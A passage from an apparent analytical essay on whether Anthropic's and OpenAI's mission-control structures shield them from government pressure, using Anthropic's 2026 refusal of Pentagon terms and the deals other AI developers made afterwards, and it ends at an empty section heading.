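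Anthropic gave these forecasts while trying to convince a judge that it faced serious harm, so it had a reason to make them large. They also assumed that all the restrictions would take effect, but Lin suspended most of them within a month. The remaining designation bars contractors from using Claude "as part of the performance" of Pentagon contracts. It is unclear whether this covers an accounting tool that runs on Claude, for example. The lawyers in the National Law Review expect some contractors to drop Anthropic entirely to avoid the risk, which would cost the company almost as much as a broader rule.

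Anthropic's prospectus warns investors of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Customers might delay purchases, buy elsewhere or demand extra protections in their contracts. Companies list many possible risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show how likely these losses are.

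The designation did not stop the company from raising money. Its November share offering raised about $93.5 billion, more than 450 times the maximum value of the Pentagon agreement, though the share price might have been higher without the dispute.

The government did not fully break off relations either. In April, Anthropic gave some government partners access to Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use the model. A supplier with a less valuable product might not have kept these relationships.

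### Who decided to refuse

Only executives visibly acted for Anthropic. Amodei negotiated with Michael, attended the meeting with Hegseth and signed the public refusal. Heck was at the meeting and later described it to the court. In her account of the facts in the Northern District of California case, Lin mentions neither a board vote nor any action by the trustees. She had no reason to look for either, since the legal questions concerned the government's conduct, not how Anthropic decided.

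The directors probably knew about the decision, since Hegseth had threatened much of the company's business and three days is enough time to arrange a call. But they could have voted for the refusal, discussed it informally or let Amodei decide. The trustees could have encouraged the directors, or learned of the refusal from the news.

The Trust also did not yet have the full power its rules give it. Its appointees would not become a majority of the board for another seven weeks, so if the other directors had wanted to accept the Pentagon's terms, the appointees could not have outvoted them.

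Evidence that the structure made a difference would have to show that someone with power over the decision wanted to give in and that the Trust, or directors it had chosen, stopped them. Board minutes or testimony might show this. If everyone agreed with Amodei from the beginning, the refusal did not test the structure.

### Other explanations for the refusal

The evidence best fits the explanation that the founders acted on their own convictions. Amodei had written about AI, surveillance and autonomous weapons before the ultimatum, and he defended the same position in private emails and in public. His objection to autonomous weapons was partly about reliability, so he might relax that limit as models improve, but better models would do less to resolve his objection to surveillance.

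Those convictions are hard to separate from the mission because the founders wrote it. Anthropic told the court that dropping the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". But Amodei also cited Claude's unreliability, which he could have done if he ran a conventional company. Giving a mission-driven body control of a company doesn't reliably produce a refusal either. OpenAI's foundation appoints its entire board, yet OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

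Employees may also have influenced the decision. AI researchers can easily find other jobs, and OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 how much power that gives them. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, which suggests that many people in the industry shared its concerns. But this is only indirect evidence of what Anthropic's own staff thought, and it doesn't show whether Amodei would have acted differently if they had disagreed.

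Anthropic could afford to refuse, at least at first, because the government was a small part of its business. While Amodei was offering to help the Pentagon switch suppliers, the company was likely to lose only one contract. On 24 February, Hegseth threatened to cut Anthropic off from the Pentagon's partners too. Amodei may have doubted that Hegseth would do it, or that a court would allow it, but he refused knowing that far more than 1% of revenue could be at stake.

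Access to the courts explains how Anthropic withstood the government's response better than it explains why the company refused the terms. Anthropic sued ten days after Hegseth's announcement and won its first injunction 17 days later, which spared it the broadest restrictions while the cases continued. Any company with good lawyers and enough cash could have done the same. Anthropic also kept fighting after it lost in September, although by then it could expect to remain shut out of Pentagon work for months.

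## Do protections against investors also help against governments?

Anthropic and OpenAI built their structures to hold off investors, but a government can also use investors to reach a board. If investors have little power over the directors, some of that pressure should never arrive. The argument has four steps:

1. A government that wants a company to give way threatens its revenue, customers or financing.
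2. Investors fear for their money and press the board to settle.
3. Directors whom investors cannot remove can hold out longer than directors who might lose their seats.
4. A structure built against investors therefore gives the company indirect protection against the state.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best available test. The government clearly threatened the company's finances, but investors disagreed about what Anthropic should do, and there is no sign that they tried to overrule the board. The dispute therefore didn't show how well the board's protection against investors would work.

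### The threat to Anthropic's money

When Pete Hegseth announced that military contractors could have no commercial dealings with Anthropic, he put much more at risk than one contract. Anthropic had raised more than $60 billion from over 200 investors, half of it in February, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk*. Nvidia, which sells Anthropic the chips it needs to survive, also does business with the military. Taken literally, Hegseth's announcement would have forced Nvidia to choose between Anthropic and the military.

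The Nvidia example also shows a gap in the argument, because a company that loses its chip supply is in trouble no matter who elects its directors. Anthropic has since come to depend on SpaceX too, paying it $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). SpaceX is a military contractor and owns xAI, one of Anthropic's rivals. A government could put pressure on Anthropic through suppliers like these without involving its shareholders.

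### What the investors did

Anthropic's biggest backers mostly kept quiet in public. *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, declined to take Anthropic's side when the company came up in a meeting with Hegseth. Amazon had invested billions in Anthropic, but it also sells to the Pentagon and had its own reasons to avoid a quarrel. One investor said Anthropic had asked for silence, and another feared that speaking up would make things worse, so silence was not always a sign of disloyalty.

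The investors were more active in private. Amodei discussed the dispute with Jassy and other large investors, according to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026). The venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted Anthropic's executives and talked to other investors about possible solutions. Some investors complained that Amodei had antagonised officials, and one person briefed on the talks called the dispute "an ego and diplomacy problem".

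This was pressure to make peace, but Reuters did not report anyone telling Anthropic to drop its limits. The investors mainly wanted to avoid a ban on Anthropic's models at every Pentagon contractor. Some thought Amodei could no longer give in without alienating employees and the customers his stance had attracted. Others lobbied their contacts in the Trump administration to ease the dispute. A trade group whose members include Amazon and Nvidia also wrote to Hegseth on 4 March to express concern. These investors pushed back on the government too, whereas the argument is that investors pass its pressure on to the company.

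Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, interviewed six Anthropic investors and found them split. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with the company's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected it but said America's adversaries were pursuing the same capabilities with far fewer constraints. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the dispute to help Anthropic overall and thought Amodei had done the right thing even if it didn't. These six are a small sample of Anthropic's roughly 270 investors, and Amazon's opinion matters far more than any of theirs.

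Amodei had resumed talks with the Pentagon by 5 March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026). Investors may have encouraged him, but he had been looking for a deal since December. Anthropic sued on 9 March, with both limits still in place.

### Could investors have forced a settlement?

Investors had few formal ways to make Anthropic settle. The board had six directors in late February, including the two Amodeis and two Trust appointees, Hastings and Kreps. Even if the other two, Razavi and Liddell, had both wanted to accept the Pentagon's terms, they would have needed two more votes for a majority. The Trust may therefore have helped a little even before it had appointed a majority of the board, by filling two seats that might otherwise have gone to people investors preferred.

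Stockholders could also have tried to replace the directors they elected, or to assemble the supermajority that can override the Trust. Anthropic has not published how the votes were divided in March. But hundreds of investors who disagreed would have struggled to do either in the few days Hegseth allowed.

Investors had the simpler option of refusing to buy more shares. A trust can keep directors in office, but it cannot make anyone fund the company. This is the weakest point in the indirect-protection argument, because AI developers need to raise huge amounts of money. If Anthropic had been running out of cash in February, its investors could have set conditions for the next funding round even without the power to remove a director.

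The timing was fortunate for Anthropic, which had just raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion and had seen its annualised revenue grow from about $14 billion to $19 billion in a few weeks. It raised another $65 billion shortly before filing draft listing documents in June, according to Wealth Professional's *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation*. *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* (Garfinkle, 2026) puts its valuation by then at $965 billion. The threat to financing therefore turned out to be weak, and the board hardly needed its protection from investors.

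### Objections to shielding the board

A board that doesn't have to listen to investors may lose allies. In March, Anthropic's investors used their contacts in Washington on its behalf because they had billions of dollars at stake. If a government demanded something that would ruin the company, investors would have the strongest motive to oppose it, but directors shielded from them could ignore their objections and agree to the demand.

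Developers also depend on groups other than investors. A chapter of the Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence* predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will drift towards maximising profit despite their limits on shareholders, because nothing restrains their other stakeholders. The chapter is about commercial pressure, but a government that buys, licenses and regulates AI could exploit the same lack of restraint.

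In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter argue on investors' behalf that both companies let "self-appointed mission guardians" decide how much profit to sacrifice, and that such guardians can hurt investors and their own mission at the same time. In a dispute with a government, guardians might refuse a reasonable demand and leave the company too weak to pursue its mission. That risk is serious, but Anthropic's later fundraising suggests that this didn't happen there.

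### Does OpenAI's structure make acceptance easier?

Ofer Eldar, a law professor at Berkeley, and Mark Ørberg of Copenhagen Business School think the important difference is the purpose of each company's controlling body. In *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (Bloomberg Government, April 2026), they called Anthropic a "socially oriented for-profit". Its business exists to develop safe AI, and the Trust's job is to govern that business, not to collect its profits. If Anthropic takes a controversial military contract, it has to explain how the contract itself serves that mission.

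OpenAI used to work in a similar way, but Eldar and Ørberg argue that the 2025 restructuring turned it into an "income-generating for-profit". The company now competes for profit, and the Foundation can spend its share on good causes. It has begun with a $25 billion commitment to health programmes, disease research and protecting society from AI's risks. OpenAI can therefore present a Pentagon contract as income for charity, even if the work has little to do with the Foundation's mission. Anthropic cannot make that argument, so it has less room to compromise. Eldar and Ørberg see this as good for the mission but a commercial weakness.

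Their distinction is useful, but there is little evidence that it explains what happened in February. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives two reasons for signing: the military needed strong AI models, and OpenAI wanted to calm relations between the government and AI developers. It does not mention income for charity.

The Foundation would also have earned very little from the contract. Suppose the classified work was worth $200 million, the maximum value of the agreement OpenAI had signed with the Pentagon in 2025. Even if all of that were profit and OpenAI paid it out to shareholders, the Foundation's 26% stake would bring in $52 million, about 0.2% of its $25 billion commitment. The contract might have been worth more if it helped OpenAI win other government business or stay on good terms with the administration before a stock market listing, but any company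 would have those motives.

Eldar and Ørberg also say that the Foundation has few clear rules for weighing safety against income. But if the Pentagon agreement was a safety issue, OpenAI's promise to California barred the company from signing it just to earn money for anyone, including the Foundation.

Their account of Anthropic is more convincing, because the company did tell a court that dropping its limits would betray its purpose. Still, the mission allowed a lot of military work, since Anthropic insisted on only two restrictions.

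### How other developers answered the same demand

Elon Musk's xAI was the first of Anthropic's main rivals to accept the "all lawful use" standard. It had signed an agreement for classified use on those terms by 23 February, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026), and has announced no limits of its own. Axios' sources said the same day that OpenAI was "not close" to a deal.

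OpenAI reached its agreement four days later. It says it has the same two limits as Anthropic, plus a ban on high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the agreement allows "all lawful purposes", and the published clause on weapons applies only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so later changes would not affect it. In the published wording, though, only the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has a date that would tie the contract to a particular version.

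On 2 March OpenAI announced stronger language on surveillance. The Pentagon agreed not to deliberately use the models to track or monitor Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. It also confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. This partly addresses Amodei's worry that existing law permits some kinds of mass surveillance.

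OpenAI may also have kept more technical control than Anthropic had. Anthropic's limits existed only in its contract, whereas OpenAI says it runs its own safety systems, offers its models only through the cloud and involves security-cleared staff. The Intercept (2026) pointed out at the time that outsiders cannot verify this. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the military had wanted a model with "minimal refusal rates", based on contract documents the outlet later obtained in a lawsuit.

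In late April, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement says the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, according to a report carried by The Jerusalem Post. It reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions and requires the company to help adjust its safety settings when the government asks. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called the agreement's wording "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

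On 1 May the Defense Department, which the administration calls the War Department, announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" on classified networks. Two of them, Microsoft and Amazon, had long worked on classified systems, and it was unclear how much difference the agreements made, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026). One company, unnamed in the article, obtained a clause on human oversight.

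| Developer | Legal form | Who picks the board | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC with a purpose trust | Stockholders and the Trust, which did not yet have a majority in February | Refused on 26 February and kept both limits |
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit | The Foundation | Agreed on 27 February, with limits tied largely to existing law and policy; added surveillance terms by 2 March |
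| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a conventional company; gave up its own PBC status in 2024 | Musk, through SpaceX shares with extra votes | Agreed by 23 February; no limits announced |
| Google | Part of Alphabet, a conventional company | Shareholders; the founders have extra votes | Agreed in late April; reportedly has limits but no veto |
| Microsoft | Conventional company | Shareholders | Agreement announced on 1 May; limits not public |
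| Amazon | Conventional company | Shareholders | Agreement announced on 1 May; limits not public |

### What six companies can show

Investors had less power over OpenAI's board in February than over Anthropic's, and OpenAI's structure is also harder for them to undo. Governance Intelligence reports that Fried and Reiter see a "kill switch" in Anthropic's structure and consider OpenAI's particularly difficult to unwind. If protection from investors determined how a company responds to a government, OpenAI should have been more likely than Anthropic to refuse.

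The comparison is only weak evidence that mission control helps at all. Two of the six companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had a mission structure, and one of them was the only company that refused. If legal form had no effect on which company refused, there would still have been a one-in-three chance that it was one of these two.

The limits in each agreement are slightly more encouraging. Anthropic held out for the strictest terms, OpenAI appears to have obtained stricter ones than Google, and xAI has announced none. That order fits the idea that a public mission makes companies bargain harder. But OpenAI also negotiated when the Pentagon urgently needed to replace Claude, then the only model on its classified systems. By the time Google signed, the Pentagon had other suppliers. Nobody can rank Microsoft or Amazon without seeing their terms.

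These six decisions were also connected. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that, before the ultimatum, an official admitted the fight with Anthropic was a useful way to set the tone for talks with the other developers. Google, Microsoft and Amazon announced their agreements after seeing Anthropic's punishment.

Google's history suggests that other factors matter more than legal form. In 2018 it withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, after thousands of employees protested. In 2026 close to 600 employees signed a letter against the new deal, but management went ahead anyway. Current and former employees told Fortune (2026) that staff had lost much of their influence. Alphabet's founders had extra votes on both occasions, so its share structure can't explain why the company made opposite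 decisions.

Resisting government pressure also achieves less when the government can switch to another supplier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that, as of September, the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. Anthropic kept its limits, but they now protect far fewer people from the uses it objected to.

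### Does founder control explain the same outcomes?

A founder who holds most of a company's votes can ignore investors even if the company has no public mission. Musk has 85.1% of the votes in SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026. According to SpaceX's prospectus, a special class of shares lets him elect a majority of its directors as long as he holds most of that class's votes. Investors could not have forced him to accept or refuse the Pentagon's terms.

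Protection from investors therefore lets a company's leaders act on their own views, whether that means resisting the government or complying. Musk had mocked his rivals' approach to safety as "woke", and his company was the first to accept the government's terms. Amodei refused terms that conflicted with views he had already published. Anthropic disclosed its founders' 50.1% voting share only in October, and it is unclear whether they already had it in February. But Amodei hardly needed the votes, since no director or investor is known to have tried to overrule him.

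The leaders' own views are at least as good an explanation for these cases as mission control, and they also explain why Anthropic and OpenAI gave different answers. Both companies are PBCs, but Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told Time in 2024 that this form gives a board "a flexibility, not a mandate".

Mission control would matter more if a founder changed his mind, or if his successor wanted to accept terms the founder had refused. Eldar and Ørberg (2025), in *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, argue that the law should focus more on nonprofits' independence from investors than on their independence from founders. That makes sense if the danger is profit-seeking, but independence from founders matters at least as much if the danger is a government, because an official who wins over a controlling founder has no one else to persuade.

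xAI shows how little a public mission is worth when a founder can drop it. Musk set the company up as a Nevada PBC in 2023, and it gave up that status in May 2024 without announcing the change, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. Altman could not change OpenAI's mission without the Foundation's approval.

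## Could a government gain control through the trust, the foundation or the owners?

Persuasion is the quickest way for a government to gain control of Anthropic or OpenAI. Three trustees could give it a majority of Anthropic's board, and six directors of the OpenAI Foundation could give it a majority of OpenAI's. Buying shares would give it few votes at either company, and lawsuits would take years. No government is publicly known to have tried to choose either company's directors. But the Trump administration has taken stakes in dozens of other businesses since 2025, and in November 2026 it helped persuade Nvidia's board to change its position.

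### Trustees and directors from government

The trustees and the Foundation's directors each fill their own vacancies, and government officials have no vote. To gain control through appointments, a government would need the current trustees or directors to choose people who would follow its wishes. Officials could only suggest names or rely on people they already know.

Many of the people on these bodies used to work in government. Of the four trustees Anthropic had named by July 2026, only Shah had not held a senior public post. The others were Bernanke, Cuéllar and Fontaine. Cuéllar worked in the Obama White House and sat on California's Supreme Court. Fontaine worked at the National Security Council, at the State Department and in Congress, and spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon.

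Anthropic says it values their expertise. When Fontaine joined in June 2025, the company said his appointment addressed the growing overlap between AI and geopolitical risk. Amodei added that democracies' lead in responsible AI was "essential for both global security and the common good". Anthropic said Bernanke would help it anticipate how AI affects workers and economies.

Chris Liddell joined Anthropic's board eleven days before Hegseth's ultimatum. He had been finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, and later a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House. Anthropic emphasised his experience of running large organisations, but the timing suggests it may also have wanted someone the administration would listen to.

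Paul Nakasone, a retired general, ran the National Security Agency (NSA) until February 2024 and joined OpenAI's board that June. OpenAI said his knowledge of cybersecurity would help it protect its systems, and put him on the Safety and Security Committee. Edward Snowden, who had leaked the agency's secrets in 2013, called the appointment a betrayal of the public's rights.

Expertise is hard to separate from influence in Nakasone's case. A former NSA director can judge better than most people whether a contract prevents mass surveillance, but he may also be more inclined to trust the agency that would carry out the surveillance. That inclination would not amount to government control. A government has influence over a board member if it can still reward or punish him and he decides with that in mind.

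Financial independence from the company doesn't remove this risk, because trustees and directors usually have other jobs. For example, Narasimhan's company, Novartis, needs US regulators to approve its drugs. An administration could threaten Novartis over a decision by Anthropic's board, though nobody has reported such a threat.

The little evidence available suggests that these people have not given the administration control. Fontaine was a trustee and Liddell a director when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and the company kept its limits and sued.

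### Directors whom the Pentagon must approve

The US government already approves directors at some defence contractors. A company needs a clearance to handle classified information, and the Pentagon's security agency checks whether foreign owners could influence the company. If a foreign investor has a small stake and no right to a board seat, the board can usually satisfy the agency by passing a resolution that denies the investor access to classified information.

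The rules are stricter if a foreign owner effectively controls the company. Under a special security agreement, the owner keeps some board seats, but outside directors must outnumber its representatives. These directors must be US citizens with security clearances and no earlier ties to the company or its owner. Under a proxy agreement, US citizens with security clearances exercise nearly all the owner's voting rights. The agency approves the outside directors and proxy holders, and the owner generally needs the agency's consent to remove them. The US subsidiary of BAE Systems, a British arms company, has long worked under a special security agreement.

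These arrangements are meant to keep foreign governments out. The outside directors owe their duties to the company and must also protect classified information, but they don't take orders from the Pentagon on business decisions. Still, an agency that can reject candidates has some power over who becomes a director.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has disclosed such an agreement. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, helped lead Anthropic's February 2026 funding round. But the Trust and the founders decide every board election, so it would be hard to argue that a foreign investor controls the company.

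The government could more realistically apply pressure through personal security clearances. It generally requires a cleared company's top executive and board chair to hold them, and courts very rarely review a refusal. The government could withdraw a leader's clearance and force the company to choose between that person and its classified work. This threat would now have little effect on Anthropic, because the Pentagon has already moved to end the company's classified work, but OpenAI has more to lose.

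### What an attorney general can do to a charity

The Foundation is a charity, so the attorneys general of Delaware and California can investigate it and take its directors to court. Anthropic's Trust isn't a charity, and no attorney general enforces its purpose. This spares the Trust one kind of political pressure, but it also means no public official has a duty to defend it.

Voters elect both attorneys general, and Jennings and Bonta are both Democrats. An attorney general who disliked a decision by the Foundation could call it a breach of duty. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the Foundation's directors to "act in support and furtherance of the Mission". The mission of benefiting all of humanity is vague enough for one attorney general to object to a military contract and another to object to turning it down. The attorney general may also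 hire experts to review a proposed change of control at the Foundation's expense.

But he would have to convince a judge. In August 2020 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued to dissolve the National Rifle Association (NRA) over its executives' spending. James is a Democrat who had called the gun-rights group a terrorist organisation during her campaign. A judge ruled out dissolution in 2022. In 2024 a jury found that executives had misused the group's money. The judge then barred its former leader, Wayne LaPierre, from paid positions there for ten years but refused to appoint an outside monitor. After nearly four years of litigation, James had gained no say in who would run the NRA next.

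State officials could also use charity law to defend the Foundation. If the federal government pressed the Foundation's directors to give up the Class N stock, giving it up would probably count as a change of control. California would then get three weeks' notice and could ask a court to stop the directors from acting against the mission. A state cannot use charity law to cancel a valid federal order, but it might prevent the directors from conceding more than the order requires.

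Bonta's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack isn't based on charity law, so it doesn't test these powers. The closest precedent is the 2025 restructuring, which the two attorneys general changed through negotiation, without suing. A future attorney general could negotiate just as hard for worse changes.

### The threat to tax exemption

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can revoke a charity's tax exemption after an examination, and the charity can appeal within the agency and then in court. Federal law forbids the president from requesting an audit of a particular taxpayer, but Trump publicly threatened Harvard's exemption in 2025.

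Losing its tax exemption would not in itself end the Foundation's power to choose OpenAI's directors, but it would be very expensive. If the Foundation sold all its equity, which it valued at $140.2 billion, and owed the 21% federal corporate tax on nearly the full amount, it would pay about $29 billion, more than its $25 billion commitment to good causes.

A different tax decision, to treat the OpenAI Foundation as a private foundation rather than a public charity, could directly threaten its control of OpenAI Group. Under US law, public charities are those that get broad support or meet certain other tests. A private foundation and its insiders can generally hold no more than 20% of a company's voting stock, normally measured by the power to elect directors, and the Foundation has all of that power at OpenAI Group.

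The OpenAI Foundation has filed its tax returns as a public charity. If the IRS reclassified it as a private foundation, it would have to qualify for an exception, give up most of its voting power in the company or pay heavy penalty taxes. The Foundation would presumably fight reclassification for years, and there is no public sign that the IRS has raised the issue. Still, of the government's options, this comes closest to a legal way to separate the Foundation from the company.

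### Shareholders who are also suppliers

Amazon, Google and Microsoft own stakes in the AI developers, sell them computing power and also sell to the government. An official who wanted to pressure Anthropic or OpenAI could therefore start with one of these companies.

The companies that hold stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI have few votes to use on a government's behalf. Google and Amazon hold Anthropic's non-voting Class N shares. When Anthropic listed, it offered partners another $26 billion of the same class, according to Protos' *Anthropic goes public in one of the largest IPOs ever* (2026). Observer lists Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft among those partners. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI lets it vote to remove directors but not to choose them.

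Anthropic's early investors may also be able to enforce the Trust's purpose, a right held by long-standing stockholders. Google and Amazon both first invested in 2023 or earlier, but it isn't public whether their non-voting shares qualify them for this right. If they do, a government could encourage either company to sue the trustees.

The companies have far more influence as suppliers. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic will spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's, whether it uses them or not. By 10 November, Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, had reached $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due within the following year, according to Observer. OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services when it restructured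 in 2025.

These contracts show how badly a developer would suffer if a supplier cut it off. But the supplier would lose an enormous customer and reduce the value of its own shares. Anthropic also buys from several competing suppliers, so a government would probably have to win over more than one.

US free speech law adds another obstacle. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA claimed that a New York regulator had pressed insurers to drop it because of its advocacy. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf. An AI developer would still have to prove coercion, which is difficult if an official makes the threat in a private phone call.

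Hegseth's short-lived ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic came closest to using suppliers against the company. Even if the ban had worked, it would have forced Anthropic to make a concession but not given the government a seat on the board.

### State shareholdings

The US government took equity stakes in 41 companies during Trump's second term, according to a count by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Earlier administrations usually bought shares during wars or financial crises and with approval from Congress, but Congress did not approve these purchases.

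Intel's case shows how a government can use a threat to gain shares in a company. In August 2025 Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over past ties to China. Days later he announced that the government would take about 10% of the chipmaker, and said he had suggested the stake to Tan. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that the government paid up to $8.9 billion and received no board seat. The government also agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

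US Steel gave the government much more power through a single "golden share". The Japanese company Nippon Steel needed the president's approval to buy US Steel, and in June 2025 he gave it in exchange for the share. The share lets the government veto decisions such as moving the headquarters or closing plants, and lets the president name one of the independent directors. In September 2025, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at an Illinois plant after the administration objected.

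A golden share is the bigger danger for an AI developer because its holder doesn't need to own much of the company, but the company has to agree to create one. OpenAI would need the Foundation's written approval for almost any new share with voting rights in director elections. A share with only veto rights might be easier to arrange, and if it left the Foundation's rights intact, California might not receive advance notice.

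An ordinary amendment to Anthropic's charter would need the board's support and the founders' votes. But many listed companies' charters let the board create preferred shares with special rights without another shareholder vote. If Anthropic's charter does too, four directors might be able to issue a golden share, unless the rules that protect the Trust forbid it.

Ordinary shares would give the government little control. At the offering price, 10% of Anthropic would cost more than $100 billion and carry just over 5% of the general vote. A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth $70 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation the company was seeking in late 2026, and would not let the government elect any directors.

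Even so, a stake could change how the government and the developer behave. Tad DeHaven, an analyst at Cato, compares a government that regulates a company and owns part of it to a referee with money on one of the teams. A developer that the government favoured would have more to lose by refusing its next request.

Officials have discussed government equity stakes in AI developers since at least June 2026. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reports that the president named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on 5 June. Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund", and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. In July, Deutscher's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026) covered a more specific version, in which OpenAI would give the government 5%. CoinGape reports that a source told Reuters that month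 that Anthropic had held no such talks. Trump later told TIME "I might" when asked about investing in OpenAI and Anthropic.

Administration officials disagree about government ownership. BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes* reports that Michael, who negotiated with Amodei over Claude, replied "I hope not" when asked about it on 16 September.

Companies can turn these offers down. In July 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sought a 51% stake in Pure Lithium, a private battery startup, according to the Cato Institute's *The Battery Startup That Turned Down Secretary Lutnick’s Federal Takeover Attempt*. The company offered 9.9% and refused when the department insisted on 51%. The institute, which opposes these deals, doubts that any statute authorised Lutnick's demand. Pure Lithium did not need a mission trust to refuse, though it had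 far less at stake than an AI developer with federal customers and export licences.

Nolan lists possible nationalisation among the political risks in Anthropic's prospectus. The government would almost certainly need Congress to authorise a full takeover, and the Constitution would require the government to compensate the owners of a company worth over $1 trillion.

### The White House accord and the trade commission

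On 29 September 2026, six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. Amodei signed for Anthropic and Greg Brockman, the company's president, for OpenAI. The one-page document is not legally enforceable. It asks each company to take four steps, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes:

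- monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- give an internal team the power to check those controls
- hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- put an independent committee of the board in charge of oversight

The accord gives the government no formal power over any of these people. It does not create a government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Both companies already had a safety committee made up of directors, though OpenAI's belongs to the Foundation. The leaders of Microsoft and AMD attended the event but did not sign.

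The signatories agreed that the measures could later become law, and control could shift if they do. A statute that let officials choose auditors, or decide who counts as an independent director, would give the government a say in who sees a developer's most sensitive information. Trump has also said he is considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he has not explained what powers it would have.

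A government agency could also make similar terms binding without a new law. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun weeks earlier.

The FTC often ends investigations with settlements that last 20 years. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over privacy violations, create an independent privacy committee on its board and accept an outside assessor whom the FTC had to approve. Mark Zuckerberg's control of most shareholder votes couldn't protect Facebook from an agency with the power to take it to court.

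A similar settlement with an AI developer could be reasonable, especially after the attack on Hugging Face. But Trump removed the FTC's two Democratic members in March 2025, so the agency is less independent of the president than it was in 2019. Terms that went beyond the suspected violation would be dangerous, for example a right to approve the directors who decide on military contracts. The FTC is not publicly known to have asked for anything like that.

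### How Nvidia's board changed its mind

The government doesn't need any of these powers if directors choose to do what it wants. On 11 November 2026 Nvidia's board accepted the resignation of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, after he had an affair with a woman suspected of spying for China. On 17 November the chairman, Harvey Jones, said the directors did not intend to bring Huang back. On 22 November they voted unanimously to reinstate him after Trump reportedly joined a board call and convinced them to do so, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call and Convinced Directors to Reinstate Jensen*.

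In those five days, Trump publicly called for Huang's return and Vice President JD Vance urged the board to reinstate him, according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (2026) reports that officials spent a weekend planning the effort and gave the company assurances. Semafor reported that Trump joined a board call, but he did not confirm this. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," he said afterwards.

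The directors may have wanted the same outcome for their own reasons. Nvidia's shares rose more than 31% on the news, so a board that cared only about investors could have made the same choice. Nvidia also mainly makes chips, so the case did not test an AI developer. Still, the president claimed credit for reversing a board's decision about its chief executive, and the reversal did not require replacing any directors.

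A trust probably would not have helped Nvidia's directors resist government pressure. It can protect directors who fear losing their seats, but there is no report that anyone threatened to remove these directors.

### How many people a government would need

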